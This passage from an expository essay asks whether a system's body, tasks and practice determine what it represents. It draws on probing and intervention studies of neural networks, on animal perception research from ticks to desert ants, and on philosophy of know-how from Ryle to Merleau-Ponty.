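# Doing before knowing: whether skill and embodied practice determine what a learning system represents about the world

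## What is claimed and how it can be tested

A robot vacuum cleaner and a bee moving through the same living room need different facts about it. The vacuum cleaner needs its own position on the floor plan and the locations of the chair legs, but the flowers on the table make no difference to what it does. The bee needs the flowers and has no use for the floor plan. Its eyes are suited to finding them. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that bees see ultraviolet light but not red, and so pick up an iridescence on petals that people cannot see.

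Biologists, philosophers and roboticists have used cases like this to argue that a creature represents only what its body, senses and tasks require, and that practical skill comes before knowledge of how the world is. The best-known term associated with this view is *Umwelt*, which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) for the part of the surroundings that an organism can sense and act on. Researchers now ask whether the view also holds for artificial neural networks. For example, they ask whether a network trained only on the written moves of a board game can learn anything about the board without ever having played.

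### Two claims in one view

A *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system can use to guide its actions. Some writers use a stricter definition. In The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?*, Kevin Mitchell of Trinity College Dublin counts the muscle stretch reflex as only a signal, because the circuit responds when a muscle lengthens but doesn't make that information available to the rest of the nervous system. Under the looser definition, the reflex just about qualifies as a representation.

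The *task-relativity claim* is that a system's body, senses and tasks determine what it represents, so it can leave out what it does not need. The *practice-first claim* is that a system must act, or acquire a skill, before it can represent the corresponding part of the world. People often state the two together. Mitchell describes perception as an active process of sense-making that gives an animal a highly filtered, action-oriented map of its surroundings. The filtering belongs to the task-relativity claim and the activity to the practice-first claim, but readers can easily miss that these are separate claims.

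Either claim can be true without the other. Bosch and colleagues mention two image-recognition networks, one trained to tell dog breeds apart and one trained to find tumours. The networks detect different features in images, as we would expect if the task-relativity claim is true. But neither network acts in the relevant sense, because the label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture it receives next.

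For the reverse case, imagine a robot that can learn an object's weight only by lifting it. It has lifted everything in the house and stored every weight, including those of several hundred books that nobody will ever ask it to move. The practice-first claim is true of this robot because it had to lift the objects to learn their weights, but the task-relativity claim is false because the robot has stored weights that its tasks don't require. An experiment showing that animals must move in order to learn to see would therefore strongly support the practice-first claim without being evidence for or against the task-relativity claim.

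### Permission and prediction

The task-relativity claim is also ambiguous, and most disputes about it depend on which reading is meant. It can be a permission, that a system *need not* represent what it does not need, or a prediction, that it *does not* represent it. The permission implies that an engineer could build a perfectly good vacuum cleaner with no trace of the flowers' colour inside it. The prediction is that the actual vacuum cleaner in the living room contains no such trace. But its camera takes in the colour along with everything else, and the network behind the camera may retain it simply because nothing ever removed it.

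Permissions and predictions need different evidence. A single working system that lacks a representation establishes the permission for its task. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the simple example of a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game. Refuting a permission requires showing that no system could do the task without the representation, which takes a theorem or something close to it. A prediction is much easier to refute, because one system that contains surplus information is enough.

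A network can represent a fact about the world without having needed it. Sceptics are therefore wrong to infer that a fact is absent because the network didn't need it, and enthusiasts are wrong to infer that the network needed a fact because it is present.

Bosch and colleagues propose the predictive form of the hypothesis, in which a system's Umwelt *determines* its representations and the brain discards what is ecologically irrelevant. They predict this loss, rather than merely allowing for it, because keeping everything would heavily burden an animal. Processing the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would take a brain about ten times larger. This argument is good for animals but weaker for an artificial network with spare capacity. They do extend the hypothesis to networks, whose Umwelt they take to consist of architecture, training data and learning objective, but this makes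 it harder to test. If everything that shaped a network counts as part of its Umwelt, almost any finding about its insides will fit.

Hardly anyone disputes that a system can also be simply unable to represent something. Mitchell's example is the nematode, a small worm that cannot think about distant objects because it has no means of detecting them.

### Agents and networks

An *agent* is a system that acts on its surroundings, called its *environment*, and observes the effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also includes in its definition that an agent uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics, which fits the vacuum cleaner well.

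At time $t$ the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, which consists of the positions of the robot, the furniture and the dust. The robot receives only an *observation* $o_t$, here a camera image, which leaves out whatever is behind the sofa. It then takes an *action* $a_t$, a command to the wheels, and the environment moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number that measures progress, such as grams of dust collected. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions. It assigns each possible action a probability, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, based on the history $h_t$ of everything observed and done so far and the goal $g$, if there is one. *Reinforcement learning* is trial-and-error training to find a policy with a high expected total reward, and *regret* is how far a policy's expected total reward falls short of the best possible.

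This definition of a policy specifies only that history goes in and actions come out. It leaves open whether anything in between represents the world, for example by keeping track of the sofa. Zhu writes that effective decision-making *often* requires an agent to capture relevant aspects of its environment implicitly, and much depends on how often and under what conditions this is true.

A *neural network* is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, its *activations*, and the last layer gives the output. *Training* adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples. For large networks, developers usually begin with *pretraining* on a large, general set of examples, in which a language model is trained to predict the next word. *Fine-tuning* then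 continues the training on a smaller, more specific set. Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters.

Huang and Chang (2025) give a small example in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They took an image network that others had pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles on a grid. After 225 passes through the data, it made no mistakes, even on images it had not trained on. If the network holds information that is useless for counting, that information may come from its earlier training on photographs.

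### Two senses of "world model"

In the *weak* sense, a system has a world model if its internal states carry the current state of the world, or some simplified version of it, in a form that one can read off. Li and colleagues make this precise, with a vacuum cleaner as their illustration. Let $w$ be the real living room, $\alpha$ the camera that turns it into an image, and $f_1$ the first part of the network, which turns the image into activations. Let $\varphi$ be the rule that reduces the room to the robot's place on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function $g$ such that

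$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

In words: apply $g$ to the activations and out comes the position on the floor plan. In practice approximate equality will do.

The function $g$ has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the position from the raw image by itself, and the result would then be due to $g$ rather than the network. Researchers therefore usually restrict $g$ to something like a weighted sum. Li and colleagues add two more conditions to exclude trivial cases. An equally simple function must not be able to get the position straight from the input, or the network has learned nothing, and it must not be able to get the position from the output, or the task has more or less forced the result. The condition on the input is easy to fail. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough map of geography, so a map inside a language model does not by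 itself show that the network learned anything.

In the *strong* sense, a world model also carries information about how actions change the world. A robot vacuum cleaner with a weak world model represents its current position, while one with a strong world model also represents the position it would reach if it turned left now. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the strong sense to future work. In Zhu's notation, a passive model learned from video estimates $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_0, \dots, o_t)$, the next observation given the earlier ones, while an action-conditioned model estimates $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the next observation given the history *and a chosen action*. The passive model predicts what usually follows, but it may not predict what would follow if the agent did something unusual. The practice-first claim looks more plausible for the strong sense than for the weak one because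 video shows many states but is seldom labelled with the actions that connect them.

Neither sense requires a faithful picture. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that a model may infer a compact state useful for making decisions and still produce poor images.

### Reading the state with a probe

The most common test is the *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. The experimenter freezes the network, runs it on many inputs for which the property is known, trains the probe on the resulting activations, and tests the probe on new inputs. If the probe succeeds, the property is *decodable*, meaning that an outside observer can read it from the activations, but this does not show that the network uses it.

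Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can detect information that did not help a network learn its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using about 70,000 training pairs, all with both sentences in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help the networks choose an answer. They then probed the networks for tense. For one of the networks, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For a twin network trained on the same amount of ordinary data, in which tense varied, the probe was right 82.9% of the time.

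Much of this came from pretraining, because the networks started out with pretrained numerical codes for words. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random codes instead, the figure fell to 63.1% (63.8% for the twin), still above chance. They also tried an artificial task that involved no pretraining, in which the network had to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could still detect it well above chance.

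These results count against the prediction that networks lack what they do not need, but not against the permission. A defender of the prediction can reply that an unused trace is not a representation. This reply has some merit, but if only used information counts as represented, then "systems do not represent what they do not use" is true by definition and no experiment could test it. Asking what a system *can* use keeps the question open to experiment. Another result gives the defender some support. When Ravichander and colleagues shrank the network on the artificial task, it did the task equally well, but the irrelevant letter became harder to read from it. The argument that representing unneeded information uses up resources therefore seems to have some force when capacity is scarce.

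A probe can read a world model from a network's activations even if that world model has no effect on the output. In the simplest case, described by Li and colleagues, one part of the activations contains the world model and the later layers compute the output entirely from the other part. With thousands of activations to choose from, it would not be very surprising if some weighted sum of them happened to track a simple fact about the world.

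### Changing the state and watching behaviour

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, one has to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes to match, a method called *causal intervention*. Li and colleagues describe a well-known example from 2017, on a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The researchers had found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another, it wrote negative text.

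Huang and Chang used both probes and interventions on their counting network, which keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the image and one summary list that feeds the final answer. They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another, a method known as *activation patching*. In the middle layers, they replaced the activations of a square in a one-object image with those of the same square in a two-object image. The answer changed from one to two, although a probe could recover the count only poorly from those activations. In the final layers, the probe recovered the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them did not change the answer. A probe can therefore find information that the network doesn't use and largely miss information that it does use, so a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. The experiment covered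 only one network and a toy task, though the pattern held over 20 pairs of images.

The mismatch also appears in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true, and split the model's activations into separate features. The features the probe relied on most were poor guides to behaviour. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off the features the probe relied on most.

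The two tests sometimes agree. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two networks that simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. It found that simple probes could read the state of the game from the networks, and that interventions confirmed the networks used it, with correlations above 0.95.

Interventions can also be hard to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to push a language model's internal states toward a chosen answer while it reasoned in writing. The push altered the next word fragment in 20 of 400 cases at one set of positions, and the experimenters judged the result uninterpretable. They then swapped in whole internal states from other runs. This changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no intervention. The experimenters point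 out that even the change in the next mention is less impressive than it sounds, because the full state just before a word must contain whatever the later layers need to produce that word. When an intervention has no effect, the model may not be using the information, or the experimenter may have pushed in the wrong direction.

### Setting a new task

Both of these tests look inside the network as it stands, while another approach gives it something new to learn. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) postulates a world model, a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. The experimenter makes up small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, $y = g(\phi(x))$, lets the network adapt to a few examples of each, and examines how it generalizes to new inputs. This is meant to measure the network's *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when limited data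 fit several rules.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's network gets a handful of images, each labelled with whether the charging dock is within two metres. The correct label depends only on position. If the network organises what it has learned around position, it should give the same answer for two images from the same spot, one in daylight and one under a lamp. If it has relied on brightness and carpet texture, its answers will probably differ.

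This comes closest to testing what a system *can* use, because the new task gives it a reason to use information that it may not have used in the old one. A failure is harder to interpret, because the position may be missing, or it may be present in a form that the system could not learn to use from a few examples and a short round of fine-tuning.

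## Animals that represent what their lives require, from 1909

Jakob von Uexküll could not read or alter the internal states of the animals he studied, so he had to infer what they represented from what made them move. He gave the word *Umwelt* its technical meaning in 1909, in *Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere* ("Environment and Inner World of Animals"). Over the next twenty-five years he built a general scheme around the term, and he used the tick to explain it.

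### The tick's three cues

After mating, a female tick climbs to the tip of a twig. She is blind and deaf, but her light-sensitive skin guides her upwards. She waits there, for a very long time if necessary. A zoological institute in Rostock kept unfed ticks alive for eighteen years.

When a mammal passes underneath, the tick smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and lets go of the twig. The bump of landing among hairs ends her response to the smell and sets her running about. When she reaches a bare patch of skin, its warmth makes her stop running, bore in and drink. Once full, she drops off, lays her eggs and dies.

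The general pattern is the *functional circle*. A property of an object affects the animal's sense organs, and the animal acts on the object. This act changes what the animal senses next, so the old cue stops guiding its behavior and a new one can start to.

Von Uexküll thought the interesting question was why only these three of the hundreds of effects a mammal's body gives off make any difference to the tick. He compared her to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. A physiologist could describe the tick's behavior as three reflexes in a row, but he thought that description missed the question.

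The tick doesn't need to recognise blood. An older translation of the same book, von Uexküll's *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), describes experiments in which ticks pierced artificial membranes and drank any fluid behind them that was at the right temperature. If a tick lands on something cold, she climbs back up and starts again. In a forest, warm fluid behind a skin is almost always blood, so she would gain very little from a sense of taste.

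This is good evidence that an animal can live off mammals without representing them as mammals. It is weaker evidence about what a tick does not represent, because von Uexküll could observe only which stimuli the tick acted on. His account was also too simple. Ticks respond to carbon dioxide too, and many wait with their front legs stretched out and grab a passing animal rather than dropping onto it.

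Von Uexküll rejected Darwinian biology and thought that tick and mammal fitted together according to a plan. Biologists who use his concept today explain the fit by natural selection. In *What Predictive Brains Inherit*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Gómez-Sena extends this explanation to bacteria. A swimming bacterium keeps going for longer when the concentration of a useful chemical is rising and changes direction sooner when it is falling. To do this, it needs some internal trace of whether conditions are improving, but, as Gómez-Sena points out, it doesn't need a map or a representation of the food source. If that trace counts as a representation, it is about as simple as one can be, because it tracks a trend but contains no information about the cause.

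### What leaves the frog's eye

By the 1950s physiologists could record from single nerve fibres, and so could ask whether a sense organ discards information or the animal ignores it. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, chose the frog, whose visual habits are simple. It snaps at anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one, and it will starve surrounded by food that keeps still. To escape an enemy, it seems simply to leap to wherever it is darker.

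Lettvin and colleagues placed a frog facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and moved small objects over the surface with a magnet held behind it. They used an electrode to record from individual fibres in the optic nerve, or from the endings of those fibres in the tectum, the part of the brain that receives them. Earlier experimenters had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin's group also wanted to show the frog things it would eat, things it would flee from and geometrical shapes.

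Nearly all the fibres fell into four classes. Each fibre responded only to events in its own region of the view. The widths below are in degrees, and one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

| Class of fibre | What makes it fire | Width of region |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | A sharp edge that moves in, for as long as it stays | about 2° |
| Net convexity | A small dark object, or a corner, that moves in | around 7° |
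| Moving edge | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | about 12° |
| Net dimming | A fall in brightness | about 15° |

A few other fibres measured how dark it was overall. Each of the four classes ended in its own layer of the tectum and formed a map of the retina there, with the four maps lined up one above the other.

The convexity fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. The experimenters said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

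They concluded more broadly that the frog's brain never receives a copy of the light falling on the eye. This supports the task-relativity claim much more strongly than the tick does, because the brain cannot use details that the optic nerve does not carry.

The name "bug perceiver" was too strong, though, because the fibre also responded to shapes that frogs don't eat. In one of their own tests, it responded well to a dark square wider than its whole region when a corner entered first. The physiologist Horace Barlow, whose recordings they had built on, complained in 1964 that he and his colleagues did "not feel happy with the names they give their units", as quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014). In a follow-up, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues called their own account incomplete because it covered silhouettes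 but left out colour and shading.

Otto-Joachim Grüsser later showed that no type of optic nerve fibre in frogs or toads responds only to prey. The animal distinguishes prey from other things deeper in the brain, by combining signals from several types of fibre. When experimenters moved strips of cardboard past toads, the toads snapped at strips moving lengthwise, like a worm, but responded much less to strips moving broadside. Some cells in the tectum also respond more to the lengthwise strips. After damage to a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these cells, both the cells and the toads became much less selective.

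Toads also walk around a fence to reach a worm behind it, so they use information about stationary objects. When experimenters fed toads mealworms by hand, the toads came to treat the moving hand as prey.

So the cells do filter what the animal sees, but the kinds of cell don't match its needs one to one. Edges, movement and dimming are fairly general features, useful for catching flies, avoiding herons and getting round fences. An animal whose brain can recombine them can learn to respond to things its ancestors never needed to recognise, such as a physiologist's hand.

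### A compass built into an insect's eye

In 1987 the Swiss zoologist Rüdiger Wehner described the general principle in "Matched Filters". Engineers use the term for a device whose structure resembles the signal it has to pick out. Wehner argued that such filters in animals' sense organs severely limit what reaches the brain, but also spare it a good deal of computation.

The sky compass of bees and desert ants shows how this can work. Sunlight scattered by the atmosphere becomes polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mainly in one direction. This direction varies across the sky in a pattern symmetrical about the line running through the sun and the point overhead. An insect that can find this line has a compass, even when the sun is behind a cloud. It could find the line by storing the pattern for every height of the sun, measuring the polarisation at several points and working out which orientation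 fits, but this would be hard.

The insect's eye makes most of this work unnecessary. Along its upper rim are receptors that each respond best to one direction of polarisation, and these directions fan out in a rough imitation of the pattern in the sky. Suppose receptor $i$ prefers direction $\mu_i$, and light polarised in direction $\varphi_i(\psi)$ reaches it when the insect faces heading $\psi$. In simplified form, the combined response is

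$$S(\psi) = \sum_i \cos 2\big(\varphi_i(\psi) - \mu_i\big).$$

Each term is largest when the light matches what the receptor is most sensitive to. The sum therefore peaks when the fan in the eye lines up with the pattern overhead. The insect can turn on the spot until the response is strongest and take its bearings from that direction.

The built-in pattern is only approximate because it stays fixed while the sky's pattern changes as the sun climbs. Samuel Rossel and Wehner found the resulting errors in honeybees, which indicate the direction of food by dancing. When the bees could see only a small patch of sky, their dances were off by a predictable angle. Researchers later recorded from cells in crickets and locusts that are tuned to different polarisation directions, which might let an insect read its heading without turning. Whether or not insects need to turn, the bees' errors support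 the task-relativity claim, because an insect with an accurate model of the sky would not make them.

### Perceiving what matters to the body

The American psychologist James Gibson applied a similar idea to objects and surfaces in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). An *affordance* is a possibility for action that the surroundings offer to a creature with a given body. For example, a flat, rigid surface at an adult's knee height is a possible seat for the adult but not for a toddler. William Warren measured one affordance in 1984 by asking short and tall men to judge by eye which steps they could climb without using their hands. The highest step they judged climbable differed between the groups, but it was about 88% of leg length for both.

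Gibson thought that the light reaching a moving observer contains enough information to pick up affordances directly, without an internal representation. He also denied that an affordance changes with the observer's needs, so a chair still affords sitting to someone who isn't tired. Later writers often blur this point. In The Transmitter, for example, Mitchell puts affordances on a map of things the animal can detect *and cares about*. The difference matters for the task-relativity claim because, if perception depends on the body alone, an animal may perceive many possibilities it has no use for.

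In *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996), the philosopher Kathleen Akins argued against the assumption that senses exist to tell an animal how things are, using temperature as her example. Skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, in proportions that vary across the body, and they respond more strongly to a change than to a steady temperature. So unlike a thermometer, skin doesn't always produce the same signal at the same temperature. If one hand has been in cold water and the other in hot, lukewarm water feels warm to the first and cool to the second. The receptors measure the water's temperature poorly, but they give good early warning of damage to skin. Akins called such systems narcissistic because they register how the world affects the animal's own body.

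Akins's argument shows that a sense organ can be useful without being accurate about the outside world, an idea that Donald Hoffman's interface theory later took much further. But the argument doesn't show that the brain lacks accurate information. Signals that depend on both the temperature of the water and the state of the skin still contain some information about the water, and a brain that combines signals from many places could recover some of it. Akins saw that her account left something to explain, since people plainly do think about stable objects and their properties.

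Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, concerns the form of representations rather than their accuracy. A hen's food call both signals that food is there and brings her chicks running, without their first registering a fact and then working out what to do. The tick's response to butyric acid fits the same description, since one internal state describes the situation and directs the act.

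Information in this form is easy to use, but the animal can't readily put it to another purpose. In a later passage, which Fridland quotes in *Skill learning and conceptual thought*, Millikan allows that such an animal can also travel from one known place to another where it knows it will find what it currently needs. Unlike such animals, she says, people spend a great deal of time collecting facts and skills that experience hasn't yet shown to be useful.

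### Learning ahead of need

Rats seem to collect such facts too. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group found food at the end every day, and their errors fell steadily. Another group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day. On the twelfth day these rats made about as few errors as the group that had found food all along.

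One meal could hardly have taught the rats fourteen choices, so they must have learned much of the maze before that knowledge was of any use to them. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. The experiment works like giving a trained network a new task. The food gave the rats a reason to use knowledge that their behaviour had not revealed, and an observer who had stopped on day ten would have concluded that they knew very little.

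Defenders of reward-based learning replied that the unfed rats may have had other rewards, such as escaping from the maze at the end of each run. This could well explain why they improved a little, but not why their errors dropped suddenly after the first meal. The experiment does not show whether the rats had learned a map or merely what followed each turn. It is also not evidence against the practice-first claim, because the rats had walked the corridors themselves.

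The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* also stores information before it has a use for it. A forager winds across a North African salt pan, sometimes for hundreds of metres, and when it finds food it runs almost straight home. It does this by *path integration*, which means keeping a running total of its own movements. If it walks distance $d_i$ in direction $\theta_i$ on each leg of the trip, then after $n$ legs the way home is

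$$\mathbf{h}_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i).$$

The ant finds its way home by adding up all its movements and reversing the result, using its sky compass for the directions. If an experimenter picks up an ant at the food and puts it down elsewhere, the ant walks the distance and direction that would have taken it home from the food, then searches for the nest in the wrong place.

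The ant judges distance largely by its steps. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then lengthened the legs of some with stilts made of pig bristle and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, ants with normal legs began searching for the nest after about 10.2 metres, those on stilts after about 15.3 and those on stumps after about 5.8.

An ant doesn't need the direction home while it is still looking for food, but it has to keep a running total from the first step because it can't reconstruct the total afterwards. It also discards a lot of information about its route, since two quite different routes that end in the same place give the same total. Its adding is imperfect too. Martin Müller and Wehner found in 1988 that ants set off home at a slightly wrong angle after an outward trip with one sharp turn. On natural trips, with turns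 to both sides, such errors tend to cancel. All this fits the task-relativity claim.

The ants' ability to account for hills fits less well with the idea that animals represent what their lives require. Sandra Wohlgemuth, Bernhard Ronacher and Wehner trained ants of this species to walk over a series of steep artificial hills, then tested them on level ground. The ants walked roughly the horizontal distance between nest and feeder rather than the longer distance over the slopes. This ability is surprising in an animal that lives on flat salt pans.

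### How far "need" can stretch

A defender of the task-relativity claim can answer each of these cases by using "need" more broadly. The rat didn't need to know the maze that day, but rats in general need to know their way around. The ant doesn't need to correct for hills, but its ancestors may have. Both answers are plausible, but if a defender can invent one like them for anything an animal turns out to represent, the claim rules nothing out.

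Gómez-Sena faces the same problem with evolutionary "demands" and offers a sensible condition. A demand explains something if one can name it before looking at what evolved, and if it rules out some outcomes. Some research on animals meets this condition. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, survives the winter on seeds that it has hidden in thousands of places. An ecologist can establish this need in the field without knowing anything about the bird's memory. If need shapes what an animal remembers, nutcrackers should remember places better than related birds that depend less on hidden food, but should have no such advantage for colours. Deborah Olson and colleagues found this pattern in 1995 when they tested four species of the crow family.

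People are the hardest case because they learn skills that seem to do nothing for survival. Fridland's examples include solving a Rubik's Cube with one's feet and building card houses that nobody will see. She also describes an experiment where chimpanzees and children watched someone open a locked box with a pointless extra movement. Chimpanzees dropped the movement once they could tell it was pointless, but children kept copying it, although separate tests showed that they could tell the difference.

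Fridland argues that anyone who explains such skills as a way to attract mates, like a peacock's tail, must also show that they do this better than the alternatives. Hours of Tetris may show a potential mate good coordination, but a game of tennis together would presumably show it better. She suggests that evolution may have favoured the whole class of practically useless skills because practising them helps to develop flexible thought.

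That may be right, but it removes most of the detail from the task-relativity claim. If people need to learn useless things, their needs no longer predict which useless things they will know.

### Comparing species with different bodies

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that how an animal senses, moves and explores determines both what it knows and how it knows it, so there is no species-neutral intelligence separate from the body. Psychologists who compare species to find out which can plan, remember events or control their impulses usually treat differences in eyes and limbs as a nuisance to allow for, which Barton and Barrett think is a mistake.

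One of their examples is a study in which Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues showed three species of monkey a conjuring trick. The performer pretends to take a piece of food from one hand with the thumb and fingers of the other. Capuchins, which have opposable thumbs, were fooled and chose the empty hand, but marmosets, which lack them, mostly weren't. What a monkey expects to see seems to depend on what its own hands can do, although the three species differ in many ways besides their thumbs.

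In a classic test of human babies, an experimenter hides a toy several times in one place and then, in full view, in another. Babies of a certain age keep reaching for the old place, and psychologists have often concluded that they lack a stable idea of the object. But Barton and Barrett point out that a baby who fails can pass if experimenters put weights on its arms at the right moment or stand it up instead of sitting it down. These changes should make no difference if the test measured only a stored idea.

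They also doubt whether talk of representations is useful at all, since behaviour that fits a representation usually fits some other explanation too. The results with monkeys don't really support this doubt. A capuchin that looks for food in the wrong hand is acting on an expectation about something it can't see, which is a fairly good reason to say that it represents the food. The differences linked to thumbs suggest that the representation depends on the body, not that it is missing.

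Their more useful point is that when distant species evolve the same behaviour, as they often do, the mechanisms behind it are likely to differ. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an arm goes on exploring after amputation. The movement areas of its central brain have no map of the body like the one in mammals. An octopus and a crow might therefore open the same container while representing quite different things about it, and nobody could tell just by watching them.

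## Skill without stored knowledge: philosophers and robots, from 1945

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) attacked the view that people act intelligently only because they first consider some truth about how to act. He thought this view had misled philosophers about skill, and he called those who held it intellectualists.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim suits the position or how to apply it. Giving him more maxims about how to apply the earlier ones wouldn't help, because he would have the same trouble applying those.

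Philosophers usually set out the argument as two premises and an assumption that leads to absurdity when combined with them.

1. *Action premise:* whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it.
2. *Contemplation premise:* whoever uses knowledge of a fact contemplates that fact.
3. *Assumption:* knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about it.

Suppose Hannah rides a bicycle. By the action premise, she uses her knowledge of how to ride. By the assumption, this is knowledge of some fact $p_1$, so by the contemplation premise she contemplates $p_1$. But contemplating $p_1$ is also something she does, so she must use knowledge of how to do that. This is knowledge of a further fact $p_2$, which she must contemplate too. The series never ends, so Hannah could never ride her bicycle. Since people do ride bicycles, something in the list must be false, and Ryle rejected the assumption.

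In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged the regress argument's premises. They argued that the action premise is plausible only for things people do intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains this with one of Ryle's examples, in which a clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble but a clumsy person who trips does not. The contemplation premise is false if contemplating is also intentional. Carl Ginet had pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without thinking about it. If "contemplating" is stretched to cover whatever happens automatically in such a case, the action premise no longer applies to it, so the regress stops on either reading.

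This defeats the argument as listed, but Ryle didn't believe the contemplation premise himself. His opponents attributed every intelligent act to an inner act of considering propositions, and the regress does work against them. Stanley and Williamson defend a more modest intellectualism, in which facts can guide people who aren't thinking about them. Ryle had an answer to this view too, calling it a "shuffle" to say that a skilled player knows the maxims implicitly, because someone could know them that way and still play like a fool.

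He also argued from a second regress. If considering a maxim is different from moving one's limbs, something must turn the first into the second. This go-between has to both understand maxims and cause movements, so it needs a part for each and a further go-between to connect them. In 1968, Jerry Fodor gave what became a standard answer. A nervous system can break a task down into operations so elementary that it performs them without needing instructions for each, as a computer does. This stops the regress, but it requires accepting that some abilities don't consist in knowing facts.

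### What a skilled person represents

Stanley and Williamson based their account on grammar. "Hannah knows where the bicycle is" means that she knows an answer to a question, and they thought "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" works the same way. There is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride a bicycle. This condition is too easy to satisfy. In an example from Rusu's *Practical Modes of Presentation* (2025), someone knows that one scores in football by kicking the ball in a certain way, but doesn't know how to score.

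Stanley and Williamson therefore required Hannah to know the fact "under a practical mode of presentation", as *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes them. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. They compared it to a man who mistakes a mirror for a window and sees someone whose trousers are on fire. He has a true belief about himself, but he won't reach for water until he thinks of the burning man as *me*. Likewise, Hannah has to think of the way of riding in a manner that leads her to pedal.

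This manner is hard to explain without bringing in the skill itself. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) argued that the addition does not solve the problem. Alva Noë was blunter, writing that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program, which specifies a task in terms of operations the machine can already carry out. This helps, but it again takes some abilities for granted.

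On Stanley and Williamson's account, a skilled rider must represent a way of riding as available to her, while on Ryle's she needs no such state. Ryle treated even the knowledge of facts as a capacity, which Longworth (2025) describes as the capacity to act or react in the light of what one knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns that bringing mental representations into this dispute begs the question against him.

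But the regress gives no reason to deny representations in the looser sense, in which even a stretch reflex just about counts. Hannah doesn't have to contemplate anything for a state in her nervous system to track how far the bicycle is leaning and correct the handlebars.

Ryle also argued that knowing facts depends on knowing how, because it takes skill to discover a fact and more skill to use it. His example was a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't use it to work out the distance from Oxford to Nettlebed, even when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley. Ryle compared such knowledge to exhibits in a museum, as opposed to tools in a workshop. This is a version of the practice-first claim, but it gives no special role to the body, since Ryle counted mathematics and reasoning as skills and people can practise both without moving.

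### Skilled coping

*Phenomenology of Perception*, by the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, also appeared in 1945 and gave the body a central role. It describes an organist who needs only an hour's rehearsal to play an unfamiliar instrument with its stops in different places. Merleau-Ponty thought the organist settles into the instrument, much as a driver gets used to the width of a new car. He considered an hour too short to form a new set of reflexes, and he denied that the organist memorises a position for every stop.

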